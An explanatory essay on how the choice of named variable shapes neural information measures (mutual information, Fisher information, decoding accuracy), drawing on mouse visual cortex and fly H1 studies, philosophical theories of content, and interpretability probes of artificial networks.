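# Which variable does a population encode? Stimulus choice in neural information measures

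## What it means to say that a population encodes a variable

Neuroscientists say that a population of neurons encodes a variable when the neurons' joint activity changes systematically with it, so that an observer could infer something about the variable from the activity alone. The variable might be the tilt of a line, the location of an animal or the number of dots on a screen. Researchers who study artificial neural networks make the same kind of claim about the units inside an image classifier or a language model. In both fields, the evidence is often a measure of how closely the activity follows the variable, such as Fisher information, mutual information or decoding accuracy. Researchers must choose a variable before they can calculate any of these measures, but activity that follows one variable nearly always follows others too, and some of those might have scored as well or better.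 Philosophers face a similar difficulty in explaining how a brain state can mean one thing rather than another.

### A grating and many noisy neurons

An experiment on mice shows how researchers come to say that a population encodes a variable. A mouse with its head held still views a series of gratings, which are patterns of parallel dark and light bars. Each grating appears at a different angle for less than a second, with a grey screen in between. A microscope films the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, where a fluorescent indicator glows more brightly in active neurons. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in this way. They fitted weighted sums of the neurons' activity to the angle of the grating and tested the fit on separate trials. From V1 activity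 alone, they could distinguish orientations 0.35 degrees apart, whereas mice in a behavioural test could only distinguish orientations about 29 degrees apart. They concluded that V1 encodes visual stimuli very precisely, and that the later brain areas that decode V1 activity limit what a mouse can discriminate.

The *response* (r) is the activity recorded on one trial, here a list of tens of thousands of numbers, one for each neuron. A neuron's *tuning curve* is a graph of its average activity at each angle, taken over all the trials at that angle. A typical curve in V1 peaks at one angle and falls away on either side. The neuron's activity on any single trial may differ greatly from its curve, and these differences are called *trial-to-trial noise*. Stringer and colleagues explain that an observer relying on one neuron would put the corner of a screen at 75 degrees now and at 100 degrees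 five minutes later. Researchers are therefore interested in a *population code*, in which many neurons together specify the value of the variable although no single neuron does so reliably.

Pooling many neurons averages out noise that is independent across neurons, but shared noise is more of a problem. Each response can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As the grating turns, the average response moves along a curve in this space, and responses on individual trials form a cloud around the curve. A good readout can ignore noise that stretches the cloud across the curve, but noise that stretches it along the curve looks exactly like a change in the grating's angle.

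Studies disagree about how much shared noise limits the information a population carries. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded from about 330 V1 neurons at a time during the presentation of drifting gratings. They inferred that information about the direction of drift levels off as the population grows, and that some tens of thousands of neurons, a small part of V1, would carry 95 per cent of it. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed recordings of roughly 20,000 neurons from Stringer's group and found no such limit. In one mouse, they projected that information about orientation would grow roughly as the square root of the number of neurons.

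That disagreement is about quantity, and both calculations take the variable as given. The definition of noise also depends on the variable, because noise is what remains of a response after the researcher subtracts the average for a given value of the *named* variable. A neuron that reliably follows a variable the researcher didn't name will therefore look noisy. Marius Pachitariu, a member of Stringer's group at the Janelia research campus, allows for this in the Janelia article *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*. Given the right stimulus, each neuron might fire more reliably, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

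### What else changed from trial to trial

The *stimulus ensemble* is the set of stimuli in an experiment and the probability of each. In the recordings that Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed, the ensemble covered only angles between 43 and 47 degrees, all equally likely, with about a thousand trials per degree. For the analysis, they sorted the trials into two groups, up to 45 degrees and above 45 degrees. The variable in their calculation therefore had only two values, although "orientation" is the natural name for what they studied.

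In the main version of the mouse experiment, the bars kept a fixed phase, so turning the grating also changed the brightness at most points of the screen. The responses of neurons sensitive only to the brightness at those points could therefore have varied with the angle too. In a further version, the phase varied at random and discrimination became at most modestly worse, which makes this particular alternative unlikely. Testing it required someone to think of it first and then run an extra experiment.

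Kafashan and colleagues used gratings that drifted in eight directions, spaced evenly around the circle. Bars drifting in opposite directions have the same orientation, so the eight directions contain only four orientations. On average, 18 per cent of the neurons were tuned to direction, 48 per cent were tuned to orientation whichever way the bars moved, and the remaining third had no appreciable tuning. The researchers report information *about direction*, which their main analysis measured by comparing directions 45 degrees apart. Those directions also differ by 45 degrees in orientation, so a population sensitive only to orientation could have shown information in every one of those comparisons. Only a comparison of opposite directions would have revealed that it was insensitive to direction. This doesn't undermine their conclusions about how information grows with population size, but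 it shows that the amount of information measured gives little reason to label it "direction" information.

Researchers sometimes choose the label openly. *Cortical recurrence supports resilience to sensory variance in the primary visual cortex* describes an experiment using patterns that varied in their main orientation (twelve values) and in how widely the orientations within a pattern spread around it (eight levels). The researchers trained the same type of classifier on V1 activity with orientation, spread or the combination of the two as the label, and this choice determined which variable the classifier recovered. At its best, the orientation classifier was right on about 88 per cent of trials for the narrowest patterns and 39 per cent for the widest, against a chance level of 8 per cent.

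There are many variables to choose from. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* cites earlier work showing that mouse V1 neurons are selective for retinal location, contrast, spatial and temporal frequency, speed, orientation and direction. The animal's state also matters, since Kafashan and colleagues found more information about direction when their mice ran faster.

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues distinguish the *encoded variable* (s) from *nuisance variables* (n). The encoded variable is the property that a response supposedly carries information about. A nuisance variable is any other property, which may covary with s and may be what really drives the response. By their definition, the only difference between s and n is that s is the target of the investigation. Their example is a search for the brain's representation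 of ripeness in apples. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness, and an experimenter who never listed colour as a variable will have no way to notice.

### The same claim about artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each input, such as a picture or a sentence, produces a number in every unit, called the unit's *activation*, and the activations in a layer correspond to the response r. These networks are in some respects much easier to study than a mouse's brain. The researcher can record every unit, so there is no risk of missing the decisive ones, as there is when neurons lie outside a microscope's field of view. A trained network with its random elements switched off also produces the same activations whenever it receives the same input,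 which eliminates trial-to-trial noise. Researchers must still determine which property of the input the activations stand for, which suggests that poor recordings were not the only source of difficulty in studying the brain.

Researchers who try to explain networks by their inner workings usually describe them in terms of "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word has two meanings. Some writers use it for a component of the network, such as a single unit. Others use it for a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the *vehicle* of a representation and what it represents the *content*. Here, *network feature* means the vehicle, which can be a unit or a direction in the space of activations. To measure a direction, one multiplies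 each unit's activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Many researchers now think that networks spread their features over many units, as directions nearly at right angles to one another. Calling such a direction "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" already makes a claim about its content.

A *probe*, the counterpart of the decoder in the mouse experiment, is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a named variable from the activations. Williams and colleagues describe two studies from 2023 that used probing methods on language models and found that the activations revealed whether an input statement was true. The title of one paper says that the model's internal state "knows" when the model is lying. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later found that such probes had trouble generalising. This would be expected if a probe had picked up something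 that correlates with truth in one collection of sentences but not in another, as redness correlates with ripeness in only some apples. Other explanations are possible, and the probes' original success could not have shown whether they had picked up truth or something correlated with it.

### From carrying information to meaning something

A cautious experimenter can say only that a response carries information about orientation, among other things. The claim that the response *stands for* orientation is stronger, because it picks out one of those things as the content. An *informational theory of content* tries to explain how carrying information can amount to standing for something. It starts from the idea that smoke means fire and tree rings mean years of growth because each is reliably connected to what it means, and it tries to explain the meaning of thoughts by connections of the same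 kind.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known version in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which borrowed from the mathematical theory of communication. That theory measures how many bits pass from a source to a receiver on average, but Dretske wanted to define what a particular signal conveys. Dretske (1983) restated his definition in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*: a signal carries the information that a thing has some property when the probability that it has the property is exactly 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes that certain. This standard is much stricter than the statistical measures, because a noisy response to a grating may carry several bits about the angle without making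 any exact angle certain.

Even under this strict standard, a signal has many contents. Dretske notes that a signal carrying the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. A sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, if the ringing itself carries that information. The standard does exclude properties that coincide only by accident. If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, a neural state can depend on a thing's being spherical without depending on its being plastic. But when a law ties two properties together in the right way, no signal can carry information about one without carrying information about the other.

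This surplus creates two problems, and Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* illustrates both with the same example, a type of perceptual belief whose content we would ordinarily say is *that's a dog*. Dogs cause this belief, but so do foxes that are far enough away. The *disjunction problem* is to explain why the belief means *dog*, which would make it false when a fox causes it, rather than *dog or distant fox*, which would make it true in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the name to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work of 1984.

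When someone sees a dog, the dog produces a pattern on the retina, and the pattern produces a belief. The belief depends on the pattern at least as closely as on the dog, so a theory has to explain why the belief is about the dog rather than the pattern. This is called the *distality problem*, and it also arises for a grating on a screen, because information about the grating's orientation reaches V1 only through the retinal image.

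If the belief had the broader content *dog or distant fox*, it could never be mistaken. Roche and Sober allow a theory to count a few types of belief as infallible, and to treat some beliefs as being about retinal states. But they reject any theory on which misrepresentation is impossible or no belief concerns the outside world, since people and animals plainly do get things wrong. Information in Dretske's sense cannot by itself account for misrepresentation, because a signal can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Dretske therefore tied the content of a belief to the information that the underlying brain structure came to carry during learning, which is one of several proposals for explaining how beliefs can be wrong.

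Decoding studies measure error against a label that the researcher chose. If a grating is at 45 degrees and the readout gives 47, the researcher counts a mistake because the trial list says 45. The same response might have been exactly right for some other variable, perhaps one that nobody recorded.

More data may not settle the matter either. Suppose an experimenter suspects that a state means *dog*, adds foxes to the stimulus ensemble, and finds that distant foxes also trigger the state. This result favours the hypothesis that the state tracks *dog or distant fox*. To count the fox trials as errors, the experimenter needs an independent reason to think that the state meant *dog* all along. The case of brightness and orientation was different, because an experiment could vary them separately and the neurons' behaviour then favoured one of them. It is unclear whether better experiments could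 replace the experimenter's choice of variable with a discovery, or whether the response has no single content to discover.

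## How the three measures depend on the variable named

Researchers can use the same recordings to measure how well neurons track different variables, including a coarser variable, a finer one, or the original on a different scale. The effect on the score depends on the measure. Changing the scale can alter Fisher information a hundredfold while leaving mutual information unchanged, and merging some values of a variable can raise decoding accuracy from 25 to 100 per cent without changing mutual information.

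### Mutual information

The calculation begins with *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about a variable before seeing the response. If s takes each value sᵢ with probability p(sᵢ), its entropy in bits is

H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ)

Eight equally likely orientations have an entropy of 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions single out one of the eight. The conditional entropy H(s|r) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the response. Mutual information is the difference:

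I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r) = H(r) − H(r|s)

The experimenter chooses the stimulus values and the probability of each. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, note that computing mutual information requires assuming a distribution of stimuli, so neurons with the same tuning curves can have different mutual information in different experiments.

The formulas contain the probabilities of the values but not the values themselves. Any one-to-one relabelling of s therefore leaves I(s;r) unchanged, whether the researcher writes the orientations in degrees, radians or arbitrary code numbers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give encryption as an extreme case in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out a plain text from its encrypted version and vice versa, so both carry the same mutual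 information about anything one might predict from them.

Relabelling makes a practical difference when the stimuli are complicated. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated how much information mouse V1 neurons carry about 32 gratings and, in a separate recording, about 32 natural images. With all the stimuli equally likely, each set has an entropy of 5 bits. Random groups of 613 neurons came within 1 per cent of that ceiling for the gratings, and groups of 513 did so for the images. The estimates assume that neurons are independent of one another once the stimulus is fixed, which fitted the grating data better than the image data. The grating result is naturally described as information about orientation, but the images differ from one another in thousands of ways, and any property that has a different value in each image is a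 relabelling of the 32 images. If no two images have exactly the same average brightness, the neurons carry nearly 5 bits about average brightness, and the same amount about the images' file names.

The ceiling also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the variable. In a recording from the hippocampus, where some neurons fire when the animal is in a particular place, Li and colleagues divided a circular track into 32 equally probable stretches so that they could compare the result with the visual data. Dividing it into 256 would have raised the ceiling from 5 bits to 8. They varied the number of stretches from 16 to 256 and found no qualitative change in how information grew with the number of neurons, but the amount of information about position still depends on the number of stretches chosen.

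Coarser variables obey a simple rule. Let f(s) be any variable that one can compute from s, such as which half of the range an orientation belongs to. The information about s then splits into two parts:

I(s;r) = I(f(s);r) + I(s;r|f(s))

The last term is the information about whatever detail f leaves out. It can't be negative, so I(f(s);r) is at most I(s;r). This is one form of the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that no step along a causal or computational chain can add information about the chain's start. *The information transmitted by spike patterns in single neurons* (2009) applies the inequality to the neural response: when researchers sort a neuron's output into a smaller set of patterns, they can lose information about the stimulus but can't add any. Because a scene affects V1 only through the retinal image, V1 carries at least as much information about the image as about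 the scene, which later becomes a problem for some theories of content.

A researcher who searched for the variable with the most mutual information would therefore never do better than the finest description available. Adding irrelevant detail never lowers mutual information, so orientation combined with the day of the week scores at least as high as orientation alone, even if the neurons' responses don't depend on the day.

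### Dividing by the entropy

Suppose a grating has one of eight equally likely orientations, numbered 1 to 8, and a response takes one value for orientations 1 to 4 and another for 5 to 8. The response narrows the possibilities from eight to four, so H(s|r) is 2 bits and the mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the researcher instead names the half of the range as the variable, its entropy is 1 bit and the response removes all of it, so the mutual information is again 1 bit. Yet most people would say that this response encodes the half and not the exact orientation.

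Pohl and colleagues define two ratios that help express the difference. *Sensitivity* is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the variable's entropy that the response accounts for. *Specificity* is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's entropy that the variable accounts for. These terms have different meanings in medical testing, where they refer to the true positive and true negative rates. The table gives the sensitivity for four variables a researcher might name, along with the accuracy of the best possible decoder.

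| Named variable | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Sensitivity | Best decoding accuracy | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation (8 values) | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Quarter of the range (4 values) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 25% |
| Half of the range (2 values) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Odd or even number (2 values) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Sensitivity rises from 1/3 to 1 because merging orientations that produce the same response reduces the variable's entropy without changing the mutual information. Coarseness alone isn't sufficient, since the odd-or-even variable is as coarse as the half and scores zero. Specificity doesn't distinguish the first three variables, because the response has an entropy of 1 bit and so its specificity is 1 for each of them.

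Sensitivity can, however, favour a variable that is too coarse. Suppose that the response always depends on the half and that, on a random half of the trials, it also depends on the quarter. The response then carries 1.5 bits about orientation and 1 bit about the half, so its sensitivity is 1/2 for orientation and 1 for the half. Sensitivity strongly favours the half even though the response regularly distinguishes orientations within it. Specificity gives the opposite ranking. The response has an entropy of 2.5 bits, so its specificity is 0.6 for orientation and 0.4 for the half. Both ratios are correct, but a researcher who reported only one of them would already be favouring one variable over the other.

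Continuous variables cause a further problem, because their entropy depends on the units. An angle spread evenly over 180 degrees has an entropy of about 7.5 bits in degrees, 1.65 bits in radians and zero in half-turns. Changing the units shifts H(s) and H(s|r) by the same amount, so mutual information stays the same but the ratio changes. For a response that carries 1 bit about the angle, the ratio would be 0.13 in degrees, 0.61 in radians and undefined in half-turns. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that no simple measure of total variability works for continuous variables in general. Researchers often divide the variable into bins, which makes the ratio meaningful but dependent on the choice of bins.

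### Fisher information

Fisher information describes precision in the neighbourhood of one value of a continuous variable θ. The definition is

J(θ) = E[(d/dθ log p(r|θ))²]

J(θ) is the squared proportional change in a response's probability for a slight shift in θ, averaged over the responses that occur at θ. If the shift barely changes the response probabilities, J(θ) is close to zero.

Neuroscientists often model a neuron's spike count as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean f(θ). The logarithm of the probability of r spikes is then r log f − f − log r!, and its derivative with respect to θ is (r − f)f′/f, where f′ is the slope of the tuning curve. Squaring this and replacing the average of (r − f)² with the variance f gives f′²/f. The contributions of independent neurons add up:

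J(θ) = Σ fᵢ′(θ)² / fᵢ(θ)

A neuron therefore contributes nothing to J(θ) at the peak of its tuning curve, where the slope is zero, and contributes most on the flanks. A neuron that fires 20 spikes on average, with a slope of 2 spikes per unit of θ, contributes 2²/20 = 0.2. Five hundred such neurons would give J(θ) = 100.

By the *Cramér-Rao bound*, the variance of any unbiased estimate of θ is at least 1/J(θ). When J(θ) is 100, the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 0.1. As *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012) notes, the bound needs a correction if the estimator is biased. For example, a readout that answered "45 degrees" for every response would be useless but have zero variance.

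Fisher information does change when θ gets a new scale. If φ is a smooth one-to-one function of θ, the chain rule for derivatives gives

J(φ) = J(θ)(dθ/dφ)²

Suppose θ is the speed of a moving pattern and J(θ) = 100 at every speed. A researcher who plots J(θ) will report that the neurons encode all speeds equally well. A colleague who uses the natural logarithm of speed, φ = log θ, has dθ/dφ = θ and so finds J(φ) = 100θ², which is 100 at a speed of 1 and 10,000 at a speed of 10. The colleague will report that the neurons are a hundred times more informative at the higher speed. The two reports describe the same spikes but differ because an error of 0.1 is a tenth of a speed of 1 and only a hundredth of a speed of 10, so absolute precision is constant while proportional precision rises with speed.

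The integral of √J from one stimulus to another doesn't depend on the scale. It is a kind of distance, roughly the number of steps of one standard deviation that separate the two stimuli. Between speeds of 1 and 10 it is 90 on either scale. *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes* (2020) uses the fact that rescaling a stimulus can make Fisher information constant, so that the population is equally precise everywhere, without altering any feature of the neural response. Any smooth code in one variable whose Fisher information never falls to zero has such a scale, so finding it can't show that the brain uses it or that it is the encoded variable.

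Because Fisher information is local, it can also be the same for very different codes. Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, compare two model neurons with the same noise. One neuron's response rises steadily with the stimulus, while the other's rises up to zero and then falls symmetrically. The two curves are equally steep at every stimulus value, so the Fisher information is identical, even though the first neuron encodes signed position and the second encodes only distance from zero. The first carries more mutual information because its response also depends on which side of zero the stimulus lies. The mouse experiment in which comparisons of directions 45 degrees apart could not separate direction from orientation had a similar weakness.

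Azeglio and colleagues propose to blur the stimulus by progressively larger amounts, compute Fisher information at each level of blur and add up the results. The average of this sum over all stimuli is proportional to the mutual information, which fixes the problem with the symmetrical neuron. However, they have to choose the coordinates in which the blur is even; for example, blurring speed is different from blurring its logarithm. The total doesn't depend on that choice, because mutual information doesn't, but the choice affects which stimuli and which kinds of change seem to contribute most.

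### One series through a space of many properties

Real stimuli have many properties, so Fisher information about them is a matrix that covers every direction in which the stimulus could change. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) works out the Poisson case for neurons whose firing depends on two colour coordinates. For one such neuron, the Fisher information along any series of stimuli is the squared slope of its firing rate along that series, divided by the rate.

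Suppose a neuron fires 25 spikes at some colour, and its rate rises by 3 spikes for each unit of the first coordinate and by 4 for each unit of the second. A series that changes only the first coordinate gives a Fisher information of 9/25 = 0.36, and one that changes only the second gives 16/25 = 0.64. The neuron has no Fisher information along the direction in which the two effects cancel.

Now suppose that the second coordinate happens to rise by one unit whenever the first does, and that the researcher plots the results against the first. The rate climbs by 7 spikes per unit, so the Fisher information is 49/25 = 1.96. Reporting this as precision about the first coordinate would give more than five times the true figure for a change in that coordinate alone. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the change in the response along the series of stimuli presented, whatever the axis of the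 graph is labeled. The same applies to any experiment that steps through a single row of stimuli, including one that turns a grating while the brightness at each point of the screen changes with it.

### Decoding accuracy

Using a decoder involves more choices than using either of the other measures. The researcher has to label the trials, select a type of model to fit, and decide what counts as an error and how serious it is.

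The position of the boundaries between labels can matter as much as the variable's name. Orientation is circular, so any four neighbouring orientations make up half of the range, and a paper could describe any such grouping as "which half of the range". In the eight-orientation example, the best decoder is always right about whether the grating was one of numbers 1 to 4. The best accuracy falls to 75 per cent for numbers 2 to 5, and to 50 per cent, which is chance, for numbers 3 to 6.

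Accuracy also depends on how common each label is. If the researcher asks whether the grating was orientation number 1, a decoder that always answers "no" is right on 87.5 per cent of trials. The half-range response can't improve on this, because even when it points to the half containing number 1, the odds are still three to one against number 1. But the response carries about 0.14 bits about the answer, roughly a quarter of the variable's entropy. A decoder at chance level may therefore have access to information that never changes its best guess. To avoid this problem, Pohl and colleagues recommend scoring decoders by expected logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability that the decoder gives to the correct answer. This loss equals H(s|r) for a perfect decoder and is higher for an imperfect one, so the resulting estimate of sensitivity is a lower bound.

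Comparing accuracies across variables can be misleading even with perfect decoders. The best accuracy in the table rises from 25 per cent for orientation to 100 per cent for the half, but in each of the first three rows it is exactly twice chance. The response therefore looks better suited to the half if one reports accuracy, but not if one reports the ratio of accuracy to chance.

When the variable is continuous, the effect of an error measure depends on the variable's scale. Suppose that, after a response, θ is equally likely to be 1 or 100. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is 50.5. If the researcher decodes the base-10 logarithm of θ instead, the best guess is 1, which corresponds to θ = 10. Both guesses are based on the same knowledge of θ, but a squared error of a given size means something different on each scale.

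The type of decoder can matter more than all of this. Consider two units that are each either on or off, with the four combinations equally likely. The pair carries 1 bit about whether the first unit is on and 1 bit about whether exactly one unit is on. A linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold, can always identify the first variable but can be right about the second at most 75 per cent of the time. A slightly more flexible decoder can identify both every time. Xu and colleagues built a general theory of such differences using *usable information*, the reduction in uncertainty that an observer can achieve with a specified family of predictive models. If the family includes every possible model, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If it includes only linear models with a fixed amount of Gaussian error, usable information is the R² of linear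 regression multiplied by the variance of the target.

Usable information can increase along a chain of processing. For example, decrypting a message makes it far easier for a person to predict what the message is about. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but that inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

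Pohl and colleagues point out that sophisticated decoders can recover an object's category from early visual areas, although neurons in later areas respond much more specifically to category. They also warn that a higher decoding score for s than for n doesn't establish that the response is more sensitive to s, because the decoder may have missed more of the information about n. Researchers sometimes restrict themselves to linear decoders on the grounds that a single downstream neuron could perform a similar calculation. That is reasonable, but it measures how easily a particular kind of decoder could extract the information rather than how much information the response carries.

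### The direct method

In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues avoided naming the wrong property by measuring the information in a neuron's spikes without assuming which features of the stimulus matter. They studied H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that fires more when the scene moves horizontally inward and less when it moves outward. Their *direct method* divides the spike train into short time bins and treats each run of bins as a word. The variety of words over a long, changing stimulus gives the total entropy. They then repeated the same stretch of stimulus many times. Any variety among the words at a given moment of the repeated stretch must be noise, and its entropy, averaged over moments, is the noise entropy. The information is the total entropy minus the noise entropy.

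With 3-millisecond bins, they estimated a total entropy of 157 bits per second and an information rate of 78 bits per second, or about 1.8 bits per spike. Half of the spike train's entropy was therefore information about the stimulus, a specificity of roughly 0.5.

The method works without a named property because it conditions on the entire history of the stimulus, the finest description possible. By the data processing inequality, 78 bits per second is therefore an upper limit on the information the spikes carried about any individual feature of that stimulus, such as velocity, acceleration or the brightness at one point. The method can't determine how the total divides among those features or which of them the neuron encodes.

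Measuring an information rate requires a stimulus ensemble. In the experiment by Strong and colleagues, an immobilised fly watched a pattern of vertical stripes move randomly left and right, in light about as dim as dusk. They attach their estimate of the H1 neuron's efficiency to "this ensemble of stimuli". They also mention that vertical motion has no effect on H1, so an ensemble of purely vertical movements should yield an information rate near zero from the same cell.

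Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, took the experiment outdoors and rotated the fly along trajectories modelled on real flights. The information rate doubled as they improved the time resolution from 25 milliseconds to below one millisecond, and it varied with the light as clouds passed. For technical reasons, the stimuli left out sideways movement, pitch and roll, any of which might have affected the neuron. These experiments come about as close as anyone has to measuring information without assuming what the neuron encodes, but their results still depend on which movements the fly experienced, how bright the day was and how finely the researchers timed the spikes.

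### Relative quantities and objective facts

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf argues that these numbers can describe the brain even though they depend on so many choices. According to his paper *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity* (2017), the quantity of information in a neural signal is relative to the mechanism that receives it, but it can still be an objective fact.

The argument uses an imaginary animal that is active at night. The light around it is bright half of the time, dusky a quarter of the time and dark a quarter of the time. A sensory neuron has a separate state for each level, so it carries 1.5 bits about the light. But the motor neuron that receives the signal reacts the same way to the states for dusk and dark. Rathkopf calls the extra correlation *idle* because the animal can't exploit it, even though it is real and causal. If we count the two states as one,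 the information drops to 1 bit, and this is the figure that helps explain what the animal does.

Many scientists describe the dependence on a receiver in terms of what an observer already knows, which makes information seem subjective. Rathkopf replaces the observer with a biological mechanism whose capacities we can investigate. The favoured example is H1, a neuron that occurs only once on each side of the fly's brain. Lesions have shown what H1 responds to, and it connects to cells that govern the fly's horizontal turns. Ejaz, Krapp and Tanaka (2013), in *Closed-loop response properties of a visual interneuron involved in fly optomotor control*, likewise place H1 in a circuit for controlling flight and gaze. Rathkopf concedes that few neurons are so well understood. If a neuron's function is unclear, or if it has several at once, the facts may not determine a single correct estimate.

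The central claim is sound. A speed is objective even though it is relative to a frame of reference, and 1.5 bits and 1 bit are likewise both correct answers to well-defined questions about the animal. Rathkopf is less convincing in saying that experimenters filter out idle correlations when they subtract the noise entropy. The subtraction removes only variation in the response that the stimulus doesn't explain, and an idle correlation is variation that the stimulus explains but the receiver ignores. The imaginary sensory neuron has no noise, because each level of light always produces the same state. The direct method would therefore subtract nothing and return 1.5 bits, including the half bit that the animal can't use.

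The extra information that Nemenman and colleagues found at sub-millisecond resolution raises the same issue in a real neuron. It counts in Rathkopf's sense only if the cells that receive H1's signals are sensitive to such fine timing, which measuring the information can't establish. Ejaz and colleagues built their own receiver, which used the neuron's firing rate to steer a small robot. Because a receiver of this kind responds only to the firing rate, any further detail in the timing goes unused.

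Knowing the receiver does not settle which variable to name either. Once we treat the states for dusk and dark as one, the signal carries 1 bit about the three levels of light and also 1 bit about the simpler variable *bright or not bright*. As with the eight orientations and the two halves, the information is the same but the sensitivity differs, at 2/3 for the three levels and 1 for the simpler variable. If the light depended strictly on the time of day, the signal would carry 1 bit about the time as well. This fits Rathkopf's argument that a number of bits does not specify a meaning and that two signals can carry equal amounts of information about entirely different things. We can learn from the receiver which differences between signals matter to the animal, but the signals could still be about the light, the hour or anything else that changes in step with them.

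## Why correlated variables score alike, and what holding one fixed shows

A response that depends on only one variable still carries information about any other variable correlated with it. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe. A participant looks at one apple at a time while a device records a neural response, then decides whether to eat it. The researchers are looking for a response that stands for ripeness (s), but the one they find depends only on colour (n).

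### One decoder, two labels

Suppose half the apples in a set are red, the rest are green, and half of all the apples are ripe. The response is high for 90 per cent of red apples and low for 90 per cent of green ones, whether or not they are ripe. A decoder that guesses "red" when the response is high and "green" when it is low will be right 90 per cent of the time, and the response carries 0.53 bits about colour. To decode ripeness, researchers can use the same rule with "ripe" in place of "red" and "unripe" in place of "green".

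If colour and ripeness agree for 90 per cent of the apples, the relabelled decoder is right on 82 per cent of trials. The response matches the colour and the colour matches the ripeness on 81 per cent of trials, and both matches fail on another 1 per cent, where the two errors cancel. The response therefore carries 0.32 bits about ripeness, although ripeness is related to the response only through colour.

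Researchers who recorded colour as well as ripeness could compare the two labels. Only the mismatched apples (green and ripe, or red and unripe) can show which label is more accurate, and 200 trials would include about 20 of them. The colour label would be right on about 18 of these and the ripeness label on about 2.

The comparison becomes much harder if colour and ripeness agree for 99 per cent of the apples. The response then carries 0.51 bits about ripeness and 0.53 about colour, with accuracies of 89.2 and 90 per cent. Each accuracy varies by chance by about 2 percentage points from one set of 200 trials to the next, so a gap of 0.8 points is too small to detect. On average, only two of the 200 apples are mismatched, and about one experiment in seven would have none. The researchers would need about 1,200 trials to see a dozen mismatched apples, but they could learn nearly as much from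 twelve trials using only mismatched apples.

### Holding colour fixed

Comparing apples of the same colour separates the effect of ripeness from that of colour. In the 90 per cent case, 100 of 200 apples are red, and of those 90 are ripe and 10 are unripe. The response is high for 81 of the 90 ripe apples and 9 of the 10 unripe ones. That is 90 per cent of each group, so ripeness makes no difference to the response once the colour is known.

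When ripeness is held fixed instead, colour still matters a great deal. Of the 100 ripe apples, 90 are red and 10 are green, and the response is high for 81 of the red ones but only 1 of the green ones.

*Conditional mutual information* expresses this comparison in bits. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about s from seeing the response, for an observer who already knows n:

I(s;r|n) = H(s|n) − H(s|r,n)

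In the 90 per cent case, the response carries 0 bits about ripeness given colour and 0.21 bits about colour given ripeness. Of its 0.53 bits about colour, 0.32 are shared with ripeness and the other 0.21 are specific to colour.

Pohl and colleagues turn conditional mutual information into ratios, as they do with ordinary mutual information. *Conditional sensitivity* is I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), the share of the remaining uncertainty about s that the response removes. *Conditional specificity* is I(s;r|n)/H(r|n), the share of the remaining variation in the response that s explains. These are 0.45 and 0.31 for colour given ripeness, and both are zero for ripeness given colour.

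A further measure, *invariance*, concerns the nuisance variable. A response is invariant to n if it doesn't depend on n once s is fixed:

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s)

A response can carry a lot of information about n and still be perfectly invariant to it. A true ripeness response would differ on average between red and green apples, because more of the red ones are ripe, but it would be the same for a ripe green apple and a ripe red one. The response in the example differs between those two, and its invariance to colour is 0.69. If the researchers instead name colour as s and ripeness as n, its invariance to ripeness is 1.

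The next table shows the results for different sets of apples. The response follows the same rule in every set, and invariance is measured across changes in colour while ripeness is held fixed.

| Colour and ripeness agree on | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about colour (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Information about ripeness (bits) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
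| Ripeness given colour (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour given ripeness (bits) | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 |
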